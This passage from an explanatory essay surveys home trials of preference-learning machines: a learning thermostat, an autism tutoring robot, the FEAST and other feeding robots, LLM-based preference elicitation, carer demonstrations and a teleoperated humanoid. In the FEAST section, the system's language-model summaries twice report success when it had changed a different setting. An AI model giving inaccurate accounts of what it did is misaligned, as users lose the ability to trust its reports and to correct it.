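This evidence is weaker than it looks. Schneiders and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, which presumably include few people who had given up on their robots. In 21 of the 24 households, they interviewed only one person, who claimed the main responsibility for the robot, so they may have missed work that others did, such as picking up socks. Fink and colleagues gave robots to people who hadn't bought one, and found that households generally disliked changing their homes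 for the robot. The researchers also thought changes were easier for people who lived alone, since people who share a home have to agree on changes such as moving a carpet.

A robot therefore shouldn't assume that all tidying is a burden or that all of it is a pleasure. It could ask, "Would you still fold this rug if I could get across it?" If the person says yes, a robot that can tidy should leave the rug folded. If not, the person is folding it only to accommodate the robot, which should unfold it afterwards if it can.

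## What happened when machines learned from the people they lived with?

Researchers have watched only a few machines adapt to people at home. These machines learned from very different evidence, from turns of a thermostat dial to spoken requests for more ketchup. Most of the trials were short, and several involved only one or two people. Even so, they show what goes wrong when a machine acts on what people tell it, which studies of ordinary vacuum cleaners could not show.

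### A thermostat that learned from its dial

The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in 2011, was one of the first mass-market products to learn a household's preferences from ordinary use, though it isn't a robot. People turn it up or down like any other thermostat, and it builds a weekly schedule from those adjustments. A motion sensor also lets it cut the heating when everybody seems to be out.

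Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people who lived with one, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. Participants generally liked the thermostat but found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. It recorded what people did but not why. Suppose a couple turn up the heating one Tuesday evening because their child has a fever. The thermostat's record would look the same if they simply wanted warmer Tuesdays. If they turn the heating down a week later, the thermostat learns from that too, and may apply the change to evenings they didn't have in mind.

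Several participants worked around the thermostat's mistakes. They also had trouble understanding how it worked, which probably matters more for learning, because a correction is worth making only if people can predict its effect. A household that can't tell whether turning the dial will change the temperature for tonight, every Tuesday or the whole week may reasonably set the schedule by hand or put up with a cold kitchen. In both cases, the thermostat gets no more corrections to learn from.

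Yang and Newman proposed three remedies. People could flag an exception so that the thermostat doesn't learn from it, like pressing a "just for today" button on a robot vacuum. The thermostat could show people how it works while they are adjusting it. It could also ask for a little of their attention at times, rather than constantly or never. None of these requires a better learning algorithm. Flagging exceptions is probably the most valuable, but people have to remember to do it, even when they are looking after a sick child.

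### A tutor that adjusted to children

For *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2019), Clabaugh and colleagues put a tutoring robot in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven for about a month each. The robot used reinforcement learning to adjust how hard its exercises were and what feedback it gave, depending on how the child was doing. Over time it adapted to each child's level, all the children improved at the skills it taught, and their families found it useful and adaptable.

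This is encouraging, but the robot had an easier problem than a vacuum cleaner that has to learn when to run. The researchers had already defined success, so the robot only had to learn how best to achieve it. Exercises also have right answers, unlike a family's views on evening noise. The robot could have become very good at choosing exercises without learning anything about whether the child or the parents wanted another lesson.

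The children's progress alone doesn't show that the adaptation helped, since they might also have improved after a month of practice with a robot that never adapted. A month is also too short to rule out a novelty effect. Longer trials tend to be small. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, tested a robot that guides anxious students through therapy exercises. Their laboratory study had 103 participants, but their six-week home study had only four.

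### Telling a feeding robot what to change

Robots that feed people who can't feed themselves are a harder test, because they repeatedly bring a fork to the face of someone who may be unable to push it away. People also want very different things from them. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) consulted 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it was close to their head. Another had a breathing tube and had to eat slowly. A third warned that the robot would need updating as their disease progressed.

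FEAST is a robot arm that feeds people, brings them a drink and holds a cloth for wiping the mouth. It follows instructions instead of inferring a reward from choices:

1. The person types or speaks a request, such as "Feed me as fast as you can".
2. A language model translates the request into changes to named settings, such as a speed of low, medium or high.
3. A program rejects any change outside limits that the researchers consider safe.
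4. The language model writes a short summary of what has changed.

Two of the 21 people then used the robot at home for three meals each, over five days that began with a day of practice. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and needs the robot to put food inside his mouth. Both had helped to design the system and are among the paper's authors. They made 29 requests for changes, and these are the main things they wanted:

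| Meal | Who and where | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whitneck, alone | More speed, fewer confirmation screens, everything closer to the mouth, a button to end sips and wipes |
| 2 | Whitneck, watching television | A deeper dip in the cream, silence, only five seconds' wait before the next step |
| 3 | Howe, alone | No confirmation screens, more ketchup on the chicken, none on the apple |
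| 4 | Howe, in company | Confirmation screens again, silence, a new gesture to start a drink |
| 5 | Howe, watching television | Confirmation screens again, silence, a new gesture to end mouth wiping |
| 6 | Whitneck, in company | Silence, the arm out of the way after every bite, a 100-second wait |

Both participants asked for silence twice. The researchers started each later meal with the settings from that person's first meal, so a change made in front of the television was probably lost by the next meal. A system that learned their preferences could have made the second request unnecessary. But it would have been unclear what the system should remember, because both participants ate alone at the first meal and had company or television at the other two. They may have wanted silence because somebody else was talking, or because they no longer needed the voice prompts after practicing for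 a meal. Another meal alone would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Whitneck's waiting times show why context matters. The wait was 5 seconds in front of the television and 100 seconds in company, and the average of 52.5 seconds would have suited neither meal. Even 100 seconds was too short. Whitneck kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and said the next wait should be much longer.

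The researchers had limited this setting to between 5 and 100 seconds, so both of Whitneck's choices were at the edge of what the robot allowed. Whitneck also asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible, and the researchers then had to lower their safety limit from seven centimetres to six. A choice at the limit shows only that the person wants at least that much, so a learner should treat 100 seconds as "100 or more" rather than as an exact preference, and alert the manufacturer that the range may be too narrow.

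### When an instruction goes wrong

Instructions avoid much of the guesswork in implicit feedback, but the robot can still misunderstand them. The robot had mistaken Whitneck's leaning forward for the nod that meant a sip was over, and moved away too soon, so Whitneck wanted a button to end each sip. The language model applied the button to food and wiping as well. Whitneck needed five requests and two questions to get the right combination.

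Howe had a similar problem with confirmation screens. One of his requests reached the system as "Top show continue confirmation pages", presumably a garbled "Stop", and the system told him it would now ask for confirmation. He also told the robot not to dip his apple in ketchup, which he had been selecting by mistake. A learner would have had conflicting evidence, because he had repeatedly tapped ketchup for his apple and then asked the robot not to use it. The request reflected what he wanted, but it wouldn't have stopped the accidental taps.

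The summaries helped people find such errors, but they were sometimes wrong too. An occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST tested it on ten scenarios, and in one asked it to bring each bite without waiting for a signal. Twice the system reported success when it had changed something else. The therapist then asked whether a signal was still necessary, got a correct answer, and succeeded on the next attempt. Someone who trusted the first summary might have concluded that the robot wasn't following instructions and stopped asking.

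Some preferences had no matching setting. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken, but one setting controlled the dip for both, so Whitneck had to keep changing it between bites. A system that learned from a record of those adjustments could mistake a stable preference for constant changes of mind.

The researchers intervened 18 times over the six meals, mostly because of faults in the hardware or the web page. The arm fell after one of Howe's drinks, and the researchers abandoned another meal with him because of a similar fault. Even so, he and Whitneck rated the robot highly for safety and said it gave them more control and independence than their professional carers did. Howe had worked with the FEAST team since 2022 and knew the machine well, so his patience is a poor guide to how a stranger would react.

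### Ten meals in one man's home

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, gave users a menu of settings and direct control of the robot's arm. Five people with motor impairments and one of the project's community researchers each ate a meal with the robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The community researcher then used it at home for ten meals in five days. He is paralysed and controls his phone with a joystick in his mouth. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) identifies him as Jonathan Ko.

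Ko checked the robot's settings at the start of every meal. He spent two of the five days in bed and three in his wheelchair, so the plate, the laptop and his head were rarely where they had been the day before. He first changed the settings that the new arrangement required, such as the point from which the robot looked down at the plate, and then adjusted the robot to his taste. He wanted the fork to approach from below his eyeline, but no combination of settings achieved this.

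A learner would find it hard to separate these two kinds of change. Sometimes the light was too poor for the robot to detect Ko's face reliably, and he didn't want it moving towards his eyes on its own. He steered the arm himself, which took many commands, until he found a resting position from which one joint could swing the fork straight to his mouth. After that, he only had to press one button. In a log of settings, this would look like a strong preference for an unusual resting position, although he had chosen it to work around the unreliable face detection. A system that learned from the log might keep using the position after the detection was fixed, when he no longer needed it.

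He also thought some choices were not worth having. When the researchers discussed letting him describe nearby obstacles to the robot, he asked them to automate that step completely. The menu suited him because it covered the things he cared about and let him try each change immediately.

One component of the robot did learn. It chose among seven ways of using the fork, based on how the food looked and whether earlier attempts had picked it up. Because it learned from success at spearing food, it was learning a skill rather than a person's preferences. For the campus meals, the researchers switched it off to make the robot more reliable, and used one fixed movement instead. Their decision is understandable, since a learning robot has to try movements that may fail while a hungry person waits. The fixed movement worked in 16 of 17 attempts at one man's sandwich but only 4 of 17 at his strawberries,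 and he eventually asked the researchers to change it.

The campus meals also show why a robot should be careful about treating timing as implicit feedback. One man controlled his phone by voice, so he couldn't give a command while he was chewing or anyone was talking. He took a median of 2 minutes 26 seconds per bite, while the others' medians ranged from 1 minute to 1 minute 41 seconds. Once he talked for about two minutes before noticing that the robot was still in front of his face. A learner could easily have inferred that he liked long pauses, but he told the researchers that speed was the first thing they should improve.

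*WAFFLE* (2025) times bites with a learned model that uses wearable sensors to estimate when someone is ready, and the person sets a threshold for how assertive the robot should be. Among other tests, two people with motor impairments tried it with FEAST's robot. Keeping the estimate separate from the threshold seems sensible, because data from other people can improve the estimate, while each user decides how sure the robot has to be before it moves.

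What people don't do can also mislead a robot. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities to imagine robots that could help them in restaurants. One woman said that she often doesn't eat when she is out with friends, and just gets a drink or takes the food home. A robot that learned from those evenings would infer that she isn't hungry when she is with friends. The researchers present her habit as a sign of how much disabled people are excluded from such meals.

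### The carers' share

Ko's carers still had plenty to do. They prepared food, refilled the plate, gave him napkins and checked whether the robot had dropped anything. They moved his laptop or joystick out of the arm's way, and one put a cap on his head because reflections from his forehead were interfering with the face detector. The researchers did other work, including setting up the robot and cutting the food. An occupational therapist judged that Ko had gone from being dependent at meals to needing someone on standby, which freed one carer to do the laundry.

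Ko's carers would also decide, in practice, how often he used the robot. Mornings were busy, and one carer said that when Ko was in a rush, they had no time to set it up and had to feed him themselves. Ko considered that reasonable. Another said they would have to choose foods that he liked and that the robot could pick up. A robot that counted meals would therefore infer that Ko prefers using it at dinner and likes pizza more than ramen. Both inferences would be partly right, since he did enjoy using it more at dinner and does like pizza, but he also likes ramen, which the robot couldn't manage.

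A learning system should count a meal without the robot as a refusal only if the person could have used the robot for it. Suppose a carer has time to set up the robot for two breakfasts and six dinners in a week, and Ko uses it for one of those breakfasts and all six dinners. His breakfast rate is 1 in 7 over the whole week, but 1 in 2 when he had a choice. Most of his apparent dislike of using the robot at breakfast comes from the carer's timetable, which accounts for five of the six breakfasts without it.

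The researchers affected the meals as well. Ko said that with nobody waiting for him, he would have left the plate there all day and taken a bite every half-hour or so. He had hoped to eat while working, but he had to watch the robot and couldn't dictate while chewing. By the end of the week, he had also come to think that eating deserved his full attention. His preference may really have changed, or he may have accepted the robot's limits.

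Home trials of feeding robots have mostly relied on people who helped to develop them. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019) had a large two-armed robot feed Henry Evans, their main collaborator for years, at home. Evans, Ko, Whitneck and Howe could all explain exactly what was wrong and knew whom to tell. They are excellent sources on what a feeding robot needs, but we can learn little from them about how someone would teach one without a researcher present.

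### Preferences from a few sentences

Comparing pairs of behaviours can be exhausting for someone with a severe disability. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared this method with two alternatives. Ten adults with full or partial paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. A hidden operator controlled the robot's arm during filming, while the robot drove and spoke by itself. The participants then gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing.

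| Method | Average time | How far people got |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Finished |
| Comparisons | 30 min, the limit | About 41 of 153 |
| Feedback in their own words | 6 min 16 s | Finished |

At that rate, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. The participants found comparisons much more tiring than either alternative. However, the researchers used the most laborious version, which asks about every pair. They argue that a system selecting only the most informative questions would still ask too many, but they didn't test one.

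To use the free-form feedback, a language model first sorts a person's remarks into the categories that occupational therapists use, then proposes rules with reasons. For example, if someone feels unsafe with the robot on one side, a rule might set a medium distance by default and a larger one when the robot approaches from that side. The model then turns the rules into yes-or-no decision trees. The system repeats the whole process ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults. Two experts checked all 42 rules derived from the ten people's feedback and found that the trees preserved every one.

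That check covers the second step better than the first. People's feedback ranged from 4 words to 226, and four words can't convey much about speed, distance and announcements. For the participant who gave the least feedback, most of the settings probably came from the medical background that the system also receives, or from the model's assumptions. Participants and three occupational therapists generally approved of the results, but a person who reads that the robot will move at medium speed may approve without knowing how that feels.

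Shankar and colleagues never ran the resulting settings on a robot. They cite evidence that people give similar opinions on videos and on live robots when the task is simple. This is reassuring about first impressions, but it doesn't show how people would react after the robot had approached their wheelchair many times, or if it handled a plate less skilfully than the operator did. The therapists also noticed that the system would not reduce its announcements as people got used to the robot unless those people asked it to. The method is therefore a promising way to choose initial settings, but the robot would have to keep learning afterwards.

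### When carers do the teaching

Family members and professionals may end up teaching a care robot on somebody else's behalf. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, set out a plan to study this at Georgia Tech, in a model home instead of the carers' own. It is a protocol and has no results yet. Carers of older adults, none with a background in robotics, will guide a pair of robot arms through household tasks by hand. One group will make three visits:

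1. They practise breaking tasks into steps, and watch videos of how an expert does it.
2. They teach new tasks and get feedback. A language model comments on their plan, and they can watch the robot try the task in reality or in augmented reality.
3. They choose tasks of their own, with the same feedback.

The other group skips the first visit, so the researchers can estimate whether the training helps. If it does, part of the benefit may come from the extra session with the robot rather than the videos. The researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits and demonstrations, but these will be closely tied to which group a person is in.

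The plan measures how well the robot does the task, how accurately carers predict its performance, and what they think of the system. These are reasonable measures of teaching, but they leave out whether the older person would have wanted the task done that way. A daughter who shows a robot where to put her mother's pills is teaching it her own preference, and the place she chooses may be tidy but out of her mother's reach.

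### Robots with an operator at the other end

Some of the demonstrations that consumer humanoids learn from may come from someone who has never met the household. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a soft-bodied home humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. NEO was to do some chores by itself. For a chore it didn't know, the owner could book a 1X operator to guide it remotely, which would get the chore done and help the robot learn.

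Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, and an operator controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told her the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the product. Later versions may need much less help than this early machine. A demonstration and a sales plan also can't show how owners and operators will divide the work over a year. But having operators control a robot in the home affects what it learns.

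When an operator puts away the mugs, the recording contains both the household's choices and the operator's. The household decided that it wanted the mugs put away and perhaps where they normally go. The operator decided everything else, including which mug to pick up first, how carefully to hold it and which shelf to use if nobody had said. The operator may be in a hurry, following company rules, or avoiding a wine glass because it is hard to grip by remote control, and none of this is evidence of what the household wants.

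Suppose operators put the mugs on the shelf nearest the dishwasher 90 times, and the family moves them to a cupboard by the kettle 10 times. A pooled reward fitted to all 100 choices would favour the shelf by 2.20, even though the family chose the cupboard every time. The robot would then keep using the shelf on its own, and the family would probably get tired of moving the mugs, so the robot would stop getting evidence for the cupboard.

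The problem could also spread between homes. An operator who works for 30 families takes the same habits to all of them, and a shared model trained on the recordings may learn those habits as general preferences. Pooling data across homes usually helps a model because differences between households average out, but one operator's habits would remain because they recur in the data from all 30 homes.

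Owners may also behave differently if they know a stranger can see through the robot's cameras. Some will tidy up first, close the bedroom door or do embarrassing chores themselves. The robot would then get a lot of practice in tidy kitchens and hardly any with laundry, and its records could make it look as if these families don't want help with laundry.

A company could avoid much of this by recording who made each choice and using operators' and households' data for different purposes. The robot can learn from anyone how to grip a mug without breaking it, so an operator's movements are good evidence for that. It should learn where the mug belongs from the household, most simply by asking before the operator starts. If the family moves the mug afterwards, that one correction should count for more than the operator's 90 placements.
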